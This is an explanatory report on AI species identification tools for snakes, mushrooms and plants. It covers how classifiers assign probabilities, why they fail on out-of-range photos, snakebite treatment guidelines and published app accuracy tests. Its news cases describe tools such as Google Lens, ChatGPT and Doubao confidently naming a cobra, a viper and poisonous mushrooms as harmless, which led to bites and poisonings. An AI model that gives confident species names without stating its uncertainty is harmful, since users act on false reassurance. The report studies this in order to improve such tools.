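# Abstention and out-of-range detection in high-stakes species identification tools

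## What do these tools do, and why can answering be dangerous?

A species identification tool takes a photograph of an animal, plant or mushroom and returns a name, often with a percentage beside it. Birdwatchers and gardeners use such tools for pleasure, and a wrong name does them little harm. The danger is greater when a person with a snakebite, a doctor treating one or a forager about to cook acts on the name. Hosemann, Gries and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms to Support the Prevention and Management*, counted 52 apps and websites for snakebite. Of these, 41 offered help identifying the snake and 17 accepted a photo. Thirteen of those 17 claimed to use AI, two sent the photo to experts and two sent it to an online community. People also put the same photos into general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, which were not built to identify species.

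Any of these tools could also abstain, which means withholding a species name because an answer would be too risky. Deferral means abstaining and handing the case to a named person or service.

The Daily Tribune's *Cobra bite survival exposes risks of blind trust in AI tools* (2026) reports that a snake bit a university utility worker while he was clearing grass in Southern Leyte, in the Philippines. His colleagues first tried Google Lens, an image search tool, which identified the snake as the grass snake (*Natrix natrix*). ChatGPT identified it as a Philippine keelback (*Tropidonophis dendrophiops*). Both species are harmless. Leo Omamalin, a university official, was still worried and asked an online snake identification group, where several experts recognised a cobra. The worker had at first refused hospital treatment because he believed it could hasten death, and the region's only cobra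 antivenom was two and a half hours away in Tacloban. He travelled there and survived. Both tools had given false reassurance, which means identifying a dangerous species as harmless or edible.

### From a photo to a ranked list of names

The inner workings of Google Lens and ChatGPT are not public, so a published model is easier to follow. *An artificial intelligence model to identify snakes from across the world* (Bolon, Picek and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on 386,006 photos of 772 snake species, with code released publicly. The program shrinks each photo to 224 × 224 or 384 × 384 pixels and cuts it into patches. A neural network called a Vision Transformer then processes the patches as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Its last layer produces a raw score for each species, and a higher score means a closer match to the training photos of that species.

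A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score for species $i$ and the model covers $K$ species, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Dividing each exponential by their total makes the probabilities sum to one. For example, a model that covers only the grass snake, the keelback and a rat snake might give a photo scores of 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

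Cobra is not one of this model's three possible answers, so when the model is shown a cobra, it still divides the whole 100% among those three. If the cobra matches all of them badly and scores −4, −6 and −7, the probabilities are again 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and every score has dropped by the same eight points. The 84.4% therefore means "grass snake, if it is one of these three". Some unfamiliar photos do produce a flatter spread, which a designer can use as a warning sign, but the formula does not guarantee this.

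A closed-set classifier must choose among the species it was trained on. Open-set recognition also allows the output "none of these", but it needs extra machinery to do so. A chatbot writes free text, so it could write "I can't tell" as easily as a name, but in the Southern Leyte case it gave a name.

Bolon and colleagues added two refinements. The program runs the original photo and three flipped or rotated copies through the network and averages the four sets of probabilities. It then removes every species that does not live in the country where the photo was taken, which raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.0% on 23,673 test photos. A filter like this would have removed the grass snake, which does not live in the Philippines, but not the keelback, which does.

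### Four ways to get the wrong name

An accuracy of 96% is a good result, but it applies to the snakes that hobbyists photograph and the kind of photos they upload. Under other conditions, and sometimes even under these, the tool can misidentify a snake for at least four reasons, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

The species in a user's photo may be missing from the tool's training photos. Bolon and colleagues required ten photos per species, and only about a fifth of the world's 3,921 snake species had that many. Of the 292 venomous species that the World Health Organization (WHO) lists as medically important, 94 did not. The bandy-bandy, a black-and-white Australian burrowing snake, got a perfect test score with only 522 training photos. But five similar species in the same genus had too few photos to be included in the model, and the researchers suspect that including them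 would have lowered the score. The model would quite likely identify a photo of any of the five as a bandy-bandy. Fixing this requires an output for "none of these" or photos of the missing species, because more photos of bandy-bandies would not help. Users can't check for the gap themselves, since Hosemann and colleagues found that none of the AI apps they reviewed disclosed its training data.

A different failure comes from a changed mix of species. The common garter snake of North America had 22,163 training photos and the rarest species had ten, and Bolon and colleagues expect a species with few photos to be mistaken for one with many. Suppose a harmless snake and a venomous one look alike, and the harmless one made up 90% of the training photos of the pair. For some photo the model gives 80% harmless, 20% venomous. In a district where the two are equally common, the correction is to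 multiply each probability by the species' local share, divide by its share in training, and rescale:

$$0.80 \times \frac{0.5}{0.9} = 0.44, \qquad 0.20 \times \frac{0.5}{0.1} = 1.00$$

After rescaling, the same photo gives 31% harmless and 69% venomous. Rescaling doesn't require retraining the model, provided its percentages were accurate for the training mix. It does require knowing the local shares, also called base rates, which are hard to come by for snakebite. *Supervised Learning Computer Vision Benchmark for Snake Species Identification From Photographs* (2021) reports that the snake is never identified in nearly half of bites worldwide.

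Sometimes a photo doesn't contain enough detail to identify the snake. After the program shrinks the picture to 224 pixels across, a snake that fills a tenth of the width is about 22 pixels long. Bolon and colleagues trained their model on artificially blurred, rotated and recompressed copies, which helps it tolerate bad photos, but training can't restore scales that the camera never recorded. The remedy is a better photo, or no answer if taking another photo would mean going near the snake.

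An out-of-range input is a photo that the model's training did not prepare it for, because the species or region is new to the model or the image is too poor to read.

A model can also confuse look-alike species, even when it has plenty of good photos of both. Bolon and colleagues had trouble with pairs such as *Agkistrodon piscivorus* and *A. conanti*, which taxonomists separated mainly on molecular evidence and geography, so even the labels on the training photos are unreliable. Confusing those two hardly matters because both are venomous cottonmouths, but confusing two mushrooms can be dangerous. In a case reported by the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 in *“经AI认证为无毒”，一人吃完野蘑菇进了ICU* (2026), the chatbot Doubao labelled a user's mushrooms as shaggy ink caps, an edible species, and the user ate them and fell ill. Li Liang, a vice president of the Douyin Group, replied that Doubao's answer had also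 named a highly poisonous look-alike and strongly advised against eating the mushrooms if they were wild.

That answer gave a name first, so it was not abstention. When two species look alike, a tool can give both names equal prominence and base its advice on the more dangerous species. It can also prompt the user for a feature that distinguishes them, such as spore colour.

### The danger label comes after the name

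The model produces a species name, and the words "venomous" or "edible" come from a table where someone has labelled each species. No step in this process measures venom or poison. A developer could train a model to output "dangerous" directly, but its training labels would normally come from the same table.

A species can be relabelled as venomous without any change in the animal. In 2026 the herpetologists Alessandro Paterna and Grégoire Meier proposed reclassifying the smooth snake, a small constrictor found in Britain, as venomous. Discover Wildlife's *We thought Britain only had one venomous snake* reports that five specimens had sheathed rear fangs linked to a venom-producing gland. A prolonged bite once gave Paterna itching and redness for less than an hour. The two researchers stress that the species poses no threat to people, and Wüster (2026), in *A new venomous British snake?*,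 treats the finding as settling a leftover question. If an app's owner accepts the proposal and updates the table that links species to warnings, the same photo will yield the same species name and percentage but the opposite warning.

Whether a snake is venomous is only a rough guide to whether it is dangerous. Bolon and colleagues count about 700 venomous snake species, more than twice the number on WHO's list of medically important species.

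Looking up only the top name also discards information. Suppose the ranked list has a harmless species at 40% and three dangerous vipers at 20% each. The top name is harmless, but by the model's figures there is a 60% chance that the snake is dangerous.

### How many people snakebite harms

Estimates of the harm from snakebite rose sharply in August 2026. *Estimates of global burden of snakebite* (Ediriweera, Kasturiratne and colleagues, 2026) gives a low estimate of 2.1 million envenomings and 274,000 deaths a year, and a high estimate of 7 million envenomings and 513,000 deaths. Envenoming is illness from injected venom, and not every bite by a venomous snake causes it. The two estimates are scenarios, not the ends of an error bar. For countries outside the high-income group, the low estimate assumes the level of harm that hospital data would show. The high estimate assumes the level that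 community surveys would show, since surveys also reach people who never went to a hospital.

Both estimates exceed the death toll WHO uses. WHO's *Snakebite envenoming* (2023) gives 81,410 to 137,880 deaths a year, and its *International Snakebite Awareness Day 2026 (ISBAD ’26)* (2026) still gives "over 80,000". The new low estimate is about twice the top of WHO's range, and the high estimate is nearly four times the top.

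The new work's estimates of deaths are less certain than its estimates of envenomings. Its low estimate puts envenomings within WHO's range of 1.8 to 2.7 million but implies that 13% of envenomed people die, compared with about 5% in WHO's figures. Ediriweera and colleagues modelled deaths and envenomings separately and advise caution with that ratio. Of the 170 countries with venomous snakes, 100 had no robust data on deaths.

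Even if the estimated death totals are off, photo identification has a problem because most of the photos come from a region with few deaths. The United States and Canada supplied 77% of Bolon and colleagues' photos, while North America has an estimated 35 deaths a year. Sub-Saharan Africa has 45% of the estimated deaths, but all of Africa supplied 1.8% of the photos. Hosemann and colleagues found three mobile apps aimed at the continent.

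### Who is asking, and what they are about to do

*Snakebite and snake identification* (Ruiz de Castañeda, Durso and colleagues, 2019) proposed photo identification for victims, bystanders and health workers. These people may all have the same photo, but each loses something different if the tool doesn't give an answer.

Someone who has just been bitten by a snake must decide whether to travel for treatment. *Identifying the snake*, a review of 150 publications, found that on average 70% of victims or bystanders saw the snake, and that 38% caught or killed it and took it to the clinic. Catching or killing the snake risks a second bite, so taking a photo from a safe distance is safer. But the journey to treatment can be long, and a tool that names a harmless species gives a reluctant patient a reason to stay at home. If the tool doesn't name a species, the patient still has a suspected snakebite,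 and it is still sensible to go.

People also consult these tools before anyone has been hurt. *AI Misidentification Led to a Critical Snakebite* (2026), from the Israeli hospital Rambam Health Care Campus, describes a group of young women in the Jordan Valley who photographed a snake and uploaded the pictures to several AI platforms. All the platforms identified it as a harmless species. One of the women, aged 18, tried to move the snake so that nobody would step on it in the dark. It was an Ein Gedi viper, and it bit her. She was flown to the hospital by helicopter in critical condition. If the platforms had given no answer, she could have safely left the snake alone.

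Foragers are in much the same position, since they lose only a meal when a tool declines to answer. 长江日报's *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口吃下剧毒蘑菇，9岁男孩生死抢救8天* (2026) describes a Chinese family of three who cooked and ate wild mushrooms after an AI tool labelled them non-toxic. The nine-year-old son developed acute liver failure and spent eight days in intensive care. Boiling, frying and drying do not destroy the poisons involved, so cooking does not make the mushrooms safe. In another case, which 科技日报 covered in August 2026, a man in Zhuji was treated in intensive care for kidney failure and muscle breakdown after the same kind of check. Shortly before that report, a journalist asked several leading chatbots about the problem, and all replied that they could not reliably tell poisonous mushrooms apart. Such a general disclaimer is easier to get from a chatbot than a refusal to name the mushroom in a particular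 photo. News stories like these can't be used to estimate an error rate, because newspapers don't report the meals that cause no harm.

Rural health workers have to decide whether to refer a snakebite patient and, where there is antivenom, whether to use it. Few have training in snakes. *A country-wide survey of knowledge and practice regarding prevention, snake identification* tested public health midwives in Sri Lanka on clear colour photographs. Nearly all (94%) could name the Indian cobra, but only 33.7% could name Russell's viper and 20.1% the Indian krait. Yet more than 80% recognised Russell's viper as venomous. Many midwives therefore recognised the danger without being able to name the species, which a tool that looks up its warning by species name cannot do.

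Hospital doctors and poison centre staff start with a patient and use the species name as one more piece of evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* (Yong, Tung and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a patient arrived at a Turkish hospital agitated and hallucinating after drinking a herbal tea. No botanist was available. Google's Gemini identified a seed as *Datura stramonium*, a toxic plant, and the doctors treated the patient on that basis. A botanist later confirmed the identification.

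A case in Gwalior, India, is harder to judge. Police photographed a snake that had bitten a head constable twice, put the picture into an AI tool and passed the result to the doctors. They gave him antivenom, and his condition stabilised. In *AI Saves Gwalior Cop’s Life After Venomous Snake Bites Him Twice*, Sam credits the tool with helping to save him. But reports disagree on whether the snake was a cobra or a krait, so it isn't clear that the tool identified the species correctly, let alone that its answer changed the treatment.

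## What difference does the species make to treatment?

The constable in Gwalior may have received the same antivenom whether a cobra or a krait bit him. Antivenom consists of antibodies that neutralise venom. Manufacturers inject venom into horses or sheep and purify the antibodies from the animals' blood. India's standard product is made with the venoms of four snakes: the spectacled cobra, the common krait, Russell's viper and the saw-scaled viper. A doctor can therefore use it without knowing which of the four bit the patient.

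WHO's *Guidelines for the management of snake-bites* (2016), which cover South-East Asia, call the species important for good care, but most of the steps they set out can be taken without identifying the snake. The same is true of the *Standard Treatment Guidelines for Management of Snake Bite* (2017) from India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare. The evidence behind this advice is fairly weak. WHO grades most of its recommendations as resting on observational studies and expert opinion, with a few comparative trials.

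### Before the hospital

A helper should calm the patient, lay them on their left side in case they vomit, and splint the bitten limb, because muscle movement spreads venom. Both guidelines reject tourniquets, cutting, sucking and herbal remedies. Some of the apps that Hosemann and colleagues reviewed recommended unsafe first aid, so a user could get bad advice even if the app identified the species correctly.

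Guidelines differ on whether to apply pressure to the wound. WHO recommends a pressure pad unless the helper can confidently rule out an elapid. Elapids include cobras, kraits and sea snakes, and their venom can stop a patient's breathing on the way to hospital. India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare tells bystanders not to apply pressure. It allows only trained staff to apply a crepe bandage, and only when the journey will take between 30 minutes and three hours. Under WHO's advice, confidently identifying the snake as a viper could therefore change first aid, though WHO also credits the pad with slowing the spread of Russell's viper venom in Myanmar.

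The patient should get to medical care quickly without walking, running or driving. Where there is no ambulance, a motorbike will do if a second passenger sits behind the patient to hold them upright.

Nobody should go after the snake. WHO suggests taking several close-up phone pictures if possible and sending them to a snake expert or poison centre. If someone has already killed the snake, it should go to the hospital with the patient, but nobody should touch it with bare hands, since even a severed head can bite. The Indian guideline forbids trying to kill or catch the snake, and VAPAGuide's *Clinical Management*, a web page for central and southern Africa, warns untrained people against capturing it. *Identifying the snake* found four publications describing people bitten while trying to kill a snake. Two of these people died: an 80-year-old traditional healer in Cameroon and a worker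 in Hong Kong.

### Watching the patient

Hospital staff check breathing, pulse and consciousness before they think about species. WHO then suggests asking where on the body the bite is, when it happened and what the patient was doing, where the snake is or whether anyone took a picture, and how the patient feels now.

India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare wants every patient with a confirmed or suspected bite admitted and observed for 24 hours. Most of these patients will be fine. The ministry estimates that non-venomous snakes cause about 70% of bites. Depending on the species, 10% to 80% of bites by venomous snakes are "dry bites" that inject no venom. Fear can resemble the early stages of envenoming, because a frightened patient may have a racing heart, fast breathing and tingling hands.

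Staff therefore have to examine the patient more than once. They check whether the eyelids lift fully when the patient looks up, since drooping lids are usually the earliest sign of paralysis. They also look for bleeding gums and track how far the swelling has spread. They can ask the patient to count aloud on a single breath, which gives a rough measure of the strength of the breathing muscles.

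The 20-minute whole blood clotting test requires only a clean, dry vessel of ordinary glass. A health worker puts 2 millilitres of fresh blood from a vein into it, leaves it alone for 20 minutes and tips it once. If the blood runs out as a liquid, venom has used up the proteins that make it clot, and WHO recommends immediate antivenom. In South-East Asia this result also means that the snake was a viper, not an elapid, so staff get a partial identification even if nobody saw the snake. This inference fails in Papua New Guinea, where the venom of taipans, which are elapids, also stops blood from clotting.

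The test can give both false positives and false negatives. Plastic tubes, or glass washed with detergent, can keep healthy blood liquid. Among taipan patients in Papua New Guinea, Paiva and colleagues (2015) found that the test detected 92.9% of those with severely depleted clotting protein and was correctly normal in 90.6% of the others. Isbister and colleagues (2013) were more critical. Some of their Sri Lankan patients with Russell's viper bites had a normal result on admission, but blood taken up to an hour later clotted abnormally. WHO objects that the venom had continued to act between the two samples. That may well be right, but it is also a reason not to rely on one normal result, and WHO advises repeating the test frequently. The *National Guideline for the Management of Snakebites* (2025) from Bhutan's Ministry of Health also includes the test.

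### The signs that call for antivenom

WHO recommends antivenom when a patient with a proven or suspected bite develops signs of envenoming. Signs in the body as a whole include:

- bleeding away from the wound, or blood that fails the clotting test
- drooping eyelids or other paralysis
- shock or an abnormal heart rhythm
- failing kidneys, or dark brown or black urine

Local signs also count as grounds for antivenom, such as swelling that covers more than half the bitten limb within 48 hours or passes the wrist or ankle within a few hours. A patient with none of these signs should not get antivenom, even if an expert has identified the snake as a cobra, because the snake may not have injected venom.

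Antivenom is too risky and too scarce to give to everyone just in case. In Sri Lanka, as many as 81% of patients given Indian antivenom have had a reaction, and as many as 43% a severe one. Thai products cause far fewer reactions, with early ones in 3.5% of 254 patients. In Australia, 25% of patients had early reactions and 5% had severe ones. Early reactions range from an itchy rash to a fatal collapse of blood pressure or breathing. An illness with fever and joint pain can also follow about a week after treatment. Skin tests don't predict most reactions, but injecting adrenaline beforehand cut severe reactions in the first hour by 43% in a Sri Lankan trial with 1,007 patients.

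Syndromic treatment is treatment chosen from the patient's signs and simple tests instead of the animal's species. India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare describes four patterns: progressive weakness, bleeding, muscle damage, and painful spreading swelling. Progressive weakness suggests a cobra or krait and bleeding suggests a viper, but the patterns overlap. In Tamil Nadu, for instance, Russell's viper commonly causes paralysis as well. The circumstances of the bite narrow the possibilities further. WHO suggests suspecting a krait if the patient was bitten while asleep on the ground at night, and a green pit viper if the patient was bitten while tending fruit trees.

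Outside Asia, the Eswatini consensus guidelines (EAF, 2025) also include a syndromic hospital pathway. According to VAPAGuide, such a pathway is necessary in central and southern Africa because in most bites there, people don't see the snake, see it only vaguely or can't reliably identify it.

### One species or several

A single-species antivenom neutralises one snake's venom, and sometimes the venoms of close relatives. A multi-species antivenom covers several snakes, usually the most dangerous ones in a region. WHO notes that many countries prefer multi-species products because identifying the snake is difficult, and that these products can work as well as single-species ones. A single-species product may be cheaper and expose the patient to less animal protein, which matters because the risk of a reaction rises with the dose.

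How much knowing the snake's species helps a doctor depends on which antivenoms the hospital stocks. The Thai Red Cross makes one antivenom for four elapids and another for three vipers, so whether the patient has paralysis or blood that won't clot may be enough to choose between them. If the hospital stocks a different antivenom for each krait species, the doctor needs to know which krait bit the patient.

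Identifying the species can also show that the available antivenom won't help. Indian antivenom doesn't cover the hump-nosed pit viper, whose bite can damage the kidneys. A doctor who recognises this snake can spare the patient the risk of a reaction to the antivenom and concentrate on supportive care, including dialysis if necessary.

Even a correct species identification may not be enough to choose an effective antivenom. Russell's viper venom varies across India, and WHO warns that an antivenom made with venom from Tamil Nadu may fail in Kerala or Maharashtra.

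New treatments could eventually make identifying the species less important. *Repurposed small molecule toxin inhibitors neutralise a diversity of venoms* (Clare and Casewell, 2026) tested existing drugs against venoms from seven species of *Bothrops*, the vipers behind most serious snakebites in Latin America. Drugs aimed at two major groups of toxins worked against all seven. These were laboratory experiments, so they don't show that the drugs save patients. But patients could take such drugs by mouth soon after a bite, possibly before anyone had identified the snake. In February 2026, WHO published its first specifications for snakebite drugs of this kind and for engineered antibodies (WHO, 2026).

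### The krait problem

Krait bites are probably the strongest case for identifying the species. A krait bite may leave no visible mark, and the patient can seem well for hours. According to India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, paralysis typically begins between 30 minutes and six hours after a cobra bite, but can take six to 12 hours or more after a krait bite. Doctors have recorded drooping eyelids as late as 36 hours after admission. The ministry's standard observation period is 24 hours, so reliably identifying a krait would be a good reason to keep a patient longer.

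Knowing the species would also affect the use of one drug, neostigmine, which can partly reverse some kinds of snakebite paralysis. The ministry rules it out after a confirmed krait bite. If the species is unknown, doctors can try it and stop if the third dose has had no effect.

ThePrint reports an Indian government figure that common kraits cause nearly 65.7% of snakebite deaths. The same government statement says that only about 22% of victims go to hospital, a number the ministry's guideline traces to a study of a single district in West Bengal. The krait figure may also be based on data from a similarly small area.

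A photo is also least likely in these cases, because kraits bite at night, often while people are asleep. *Identifying the snake* lists them among the snakes that victims tend not to see. Indian doctors have misdiagnosed such patients with appendicitis, stroke or food poisoning. Without a picture, doctors have to rely on the circumstances and the drooping eyelids.

### People misidentify snakes too

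*Identifying the snake* reviewed 33,827 snakebite cases, of which 18,065 (53%) had the snake identified to species or genus. The true share is probably lower, because 13 of the studies enrolled only patients who had brought the snake with them. Those studies also inflate the share of snakes caught or killed, which falls from 38% to 18% when they and a couple of single-case reports are excluded. Even in a rich country like the United States, only 45% of bites from 2013 to 2015 had a species on record, according to *Supervised Learning Computer Vision Benchmark for Snake Species Identification From Photographs*.

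Hospital staff make mistakes even when they can see the snake. *Identifying the snake* compares three studies in which experts re-examined dead snakes that staff had named. Staff were wrong about 17 of 44 snakes in India (39%), 51 of 860 in Sri Lanka (6%) and 27 of 1,631 in Thailand (2%). The Indian sample is small, and the spread suggests that error rates depend heavily on the local snakes and on who identifies them. When experts checked pictures sent to a poison centre in the United States, they found that health workers had correctly identified 68% of copperheads and 74% of cottonmouths.

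Patients are worse at identifying snakes than most of these staff. Of 158 Sri Lankan patients who said they recognised the snake, 104 were right. In parts of South Africa, people use "mamba" for any snake.

The hump-nosed pit viper accounted for 36 of the 51 Sri Lankan errors. Each time, staff mistook it for a Russell's viper and gave antivenom unnecessarily. In south-west India, staff mistook five hump-nosed vipers for saw-scaled vipers. Those patients received an antivenom that doesn't cover the species, and two of them had a serious reaction to it.

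Altogether the review lists 106 misidentifications that led to poor treatment. They divide very unevenly:

| Actual snake | Mistaken for | Cases | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venomous | Another venomous species | 61 | Wrong, late or unnecessary antivenom |
| Harmless or mildly venomous | A venomous species | 43 | Unnecessary antivenom |
| Venomous | A harmless species | 2 | Late antivenom |

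Some patients have received the wrong antivenom because one venomous snake was mistaken for another. In Thailand, medical staff mistook Malayan kraits for banded kraits in eight cases and gave the patients banded krait antivenom. The patients died, although it isn't possible to tell from the review how many would have survived with the right antivenom. In Australia, a park ranger mistook a tiger snake for a brown snake. The 13-year-old patient first received the wrong antivenom and spent 53 days in hospital.

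### The same delay with mushrooms

Amatoxins, the poisons in the death cap and some other mushrooms, cause a delay in symptoms much like that of krait venom. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages. In the first, the patient feels nothing for eight to ten hours on average, and occasionally for up to 36. In the second, vomiting and watery diarrhoea last for up to two days. In the third, the patient seems to recover while liver and kidney damage continues, and in the fourth, several organs may fail. Doctors who mistake the second stage for an ordinary stomach upset may send the patient home just before the apparent recovery.

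The timing of symptoms is a rough guide to how dangerous a poisoning is. Symptoms that begin more than six hours after the meal are more often a sign of organ damage, but some mushrooms cause life-threatening breathing and heart problems within two hours. A urine test can help detect amatoxins. Among 698 patients with suspected death cap poisoning in Slovakia, it missed no cases between six and 47 hours after the meal, while the blood test had no diagnostic value.

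Leftover mushrooms are better than a photo for identification because a specialist can examine them under a microscope, test their DNA and inspect parts missing from the photo. Foragers also mix edible and poisonous species by accident, so correctly identifying one photographed mushroom doesn't show that the rest of the meal was safe. Collecting leftover mushrooms also carries no risk of a bite, unlike collecting a snake. Dimitrova and colleagues accept that apps may help with early triage, but not that they can replace an expert, toxicological tests or clinical judgement.

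### Does a photo help or distract?

*Supervised Learning Computer Vision Benchmark for Snake Species Identification From Photographs* argues that photo identification could help doctors release patients with harmless bites sooner, choose between antivenoms and anticipate symptoms. Identifying the species might also have prevented some failures of syndromic treatment. In Brazilian studies where staff inferred the type of snake from symptoms, most patients did well, but two died, possibly because they had received the wrong antivenom. Syndromic treatment also requires waiting for symptoms, and India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare links a six-hour wait for symptoms throughout the body to high mortality.

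However, trying to identify the species can delay treatment. In a Hong Kong case, a hospital doctor and a government department both mistook a cobra for a king cobra. Doctors withheld antivenom because they were unsure of the species, and the patient lost an arm below the elbow and then died. Remote identification from photos can also go wrong. Malaysia's National Poison Centre, working from a description of a photo, identified a harmless tree snake as a krait, and the patient received unnecessary antivenom.

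Software can also work from the patient's condition instead of the picture. Dimitrova and colleagues describe a model that used 14 clinical measurements to triage mushroom poisoning in Enshi, China. In a test on 245 patients, it identified 93% of severe cases, compared with 86% for physicians, and raised fewer false alarms. It still needs testing outside that region, but it helps with the decision staff actually face, which is who needs urgent care.

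A photo seems most useful when it gives staff a reason to do more, such as watching a possible krait bite for longer or calling for a particular antivenom. If the identification is wrong, the patient may spend an unnecessary night in hospital, or get the wrong antivenom if staff act on the identification alone. Using a photo to do less is riskier. WHO allows staff to discharge a patient quickly when the snake is obviously harmless, whereas under the Indian guideline every patient stays for 24 hours. Quick discharge depends on a correct identification, and WHO itself warns that even experienced medical staff confuse harmless snakes with venomous ones.

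### When "harmless" is wrong

Only two of the 106 misidentifications in *Identifying the snake* were cases of false reassurance, but it may be more common than this suggests, because nearly all the cases come from hospitals and a person who believes the snake was harmless may never go to one. Hospital staff with a dead snake and a frightened patient may also lean towards caution, and there is no reason to expect the same of an app unless someone designs it to be cautious.

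In one of the two cases, a Brazilian health worker mistook a *Bothrops* viper for a non-venomous snake. The patient received antivenom late and bled inside the skull, but gradually improved. In the other, a Sri Lankan doctor mistook a common krait for a wolf snake, a harmless look-alike. The patient died 46 hours after the bite, and an expert recognised the krait only afterwards. The patient had eventually received the Indian multi-species antivenom, which covers the common krait and which the doctor could have chosen without knowing the species.

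## How often are current apps wrong, and do they say when they do not know?

An app can mistake a krait for a wolf snake, as the Sri Lankan doctor did. Several groups have tested how often apps misidentify dangerous species. For each photo, an app can give the right name, a wrong name or no name. Many tests report only the share of right names, which doesn't distinguish abstentions from confident mistakes.

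Suppose two mushroom apps each receive 100 photos of poisonous species. The first names a species every time and wrongly names an edible one 12 times. The second names a species for only 40 photos and wrongly names an edible one eight times. The second app makes fewer dangerous errors per photo (8% against 12%) but more per answer (20% against 12%). Comparing the apps both ways requires the answer rate, which is the share of cases in which a tool gives an answer. It is 100% for the first app and 40% for the second. Which app is better in practice depends on what people do with the 60 mushrooms the second app leaves unidentified.

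### Three snake apps and 24 photos

After reviewing snakebite tools, Hosemann and colleagues ran a small test of three apps: the only web-based AI tool they had found, a general reptile app, and a snakebite-specific app picked at random. They excluded apps with consistently poor ratings or unrealistic claims (one developer claimed more than 100% accuracy). They gave each app two verified photos of each of 12 medically important species, including Russell's viper, the puff adder and the black mamba.

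| App | Correct species | Another venomous snake | Harmless snake | Not a snake | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog Identifier Reptile ID | 13 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Snake ID – reptile identifier | 2 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| AI.Nature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The researchers counted missing results separately, but these were technical failures, including 24 from AI.Nature, rather than abstentions. The two working apps returned an answer for all 48 photos. The researchers used "not a snake" when an app identified the snake as something else, such as a worm, so those answers are also wrong. With those answers included, Snake ID gave false reassurance on 15 of 24 photos of dangerous snakes.

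The app with "frog" in its name did far better than the one with "snake", so an app's store listing is a poor guide to how well it works.

The test is so small that one "harmless" label in 24 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 21%, assuming the photos were a random sample. The photos came from iNaturalist, a public platform for wildlife sightings, so an app may have been trained on some of them, which would make the result look better than it should. Every snake in the test was dangerous, so the test can't measure false alarms, and an app that labeled every photo "venomous" would have given no false reassurance.

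The results also describe apps that the researchers found in late 2024, and this market changes quickly. Four of the 13 AI tools disappeared before anyone could evaluate them. Still, the gap between 13 correct answers out of 24 and the 96% that Bolon and colleagues reported for their own research model is too large to assume that a store app performs like a published model.

### Mushroom and plant apps

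*A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023) used photos of 78 specimens that people had sent to the Victorian Poisons Information Centre and Royal Botanic Gardens Victoria in Australia in 2020 and 2021. These photos are probably closer to what an app gets in an emergency than a curated collection would be, because poison centres get photos from people who have already eaten something or whose children have. An expert mycologist confirmed each species, and three researchers tested each app independently.

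Picture Mushroom identified 49% of the specimens correctly, while Mushroom Identificator and iNaturalist each identified 35%. For poisonous species, accuracy was 44% for Picture Mushroom, 40% for iNaturalist and 30% for Mushroom Identificator. For the death cap, it was 67% for Mushroom Identificator, 60% for Picture Mushroom and 27% for iNaturalist.

The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 100% for Picture Mushroom's overall score, which includes every possible score. A standard calculation for 49% of 78 specimens gives a much narrower interval, about 38% to 60%. The published interval may instead reflect differences among the three researchers' results. If so, an app's accuracy depended heavily on who was using it.

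The abstract gives the percentage of correct identifications but doesn't separate wrong names from missing ones. It says that Picture Mushroom "falsely identified" the death cap twice and iNaturalist once, but the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean that the app gave a death cap another species' name. The three death cap percentages would fit 10, nine and four correct answers out of 15, so iNaturalist would then have given one wrong name and, in about ten attempts, no species name, which would be fairly cautious. The phrase could also mean that the app called another mushroom a death cap, in which case the figures don't show whether the apps abstained. The study concludes that the apps, used alone, aren't reliable enough to rule out a poisonous mushroom.

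A larger test appeared in the journal *npj Science of Food* in 2026. According to *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, an Australian news report, the researchers tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photos of nearly 60 species. The worst tools were wrong more than nine times out of ten, and one tool identified a mushroom as an apple. The best failed almost one time in seven, which matches the error rate of nearly 15% in *Cueillette de champignons* (Leduc, 2026). Neither account explains how the researchers scored a missing answer, so the 15% may include photos for which the tool gave no name.

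Accuracy fell sharply when undergrowth hid part of the mushroom, the light was poor, the mushroom was still a young button, or someone had cleaned it for cooking. The last case is a problem because a hesitant forager is likely to photograph a cleaned mushroom on a kitchen counter. The news report also notes that the apps show a single name without the probabilities behind it.

Plant apps do somewhat better, but not well enough for foraging. Scimex's *Using plant ID apps to forage could land you a deadly dinner* summarises a test of Google Lens, iNaturalist, Leaf Snap, Pl@ntNet, PlantSnap and Seek on 38 species. Pl@ntNet and PlantSnap were the most accurate but were still wrong about one time in eight. Results varied more when the photo showed only leaves. This summary also gives no separate figure for photos that got no answer.

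### Chatbots in multiple-choice tests

Some tests don't let the model abstain. *Benchmarking multimodal large language models for medicinal plant identification* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in October 2025 on 200 photos of 68 medicinal plant species. For each photo, the model had to choose among four Chinese plant names and reply with one letter. Qwen3-VL-235B was correct for 90.5% of the photos, GPT-4o for 85%, Gemma3-27B for 65.5%, Llama 4 Scout for 58.5% and DeepSeek-VL2 for 58%.

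There was no "don't know" option, and the researchers marked any reply in another format as wrong. A model that declined to choose would therefore score zero on that photo, while a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time. The format also inflates the scores. If a model recognises a share $k$ of the plants and guesses at random on the others, its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

A score of 58% then corresponds to recognising only 44% of the plants, and 90.5% to recognising about 87%. These figures are probably still too high, because the researchers drew the three wrong names at random, which would seldom have included a plant's real look-alikes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the task is simpler than identifying a plant in the wild, where there is no shortlist to choose from.

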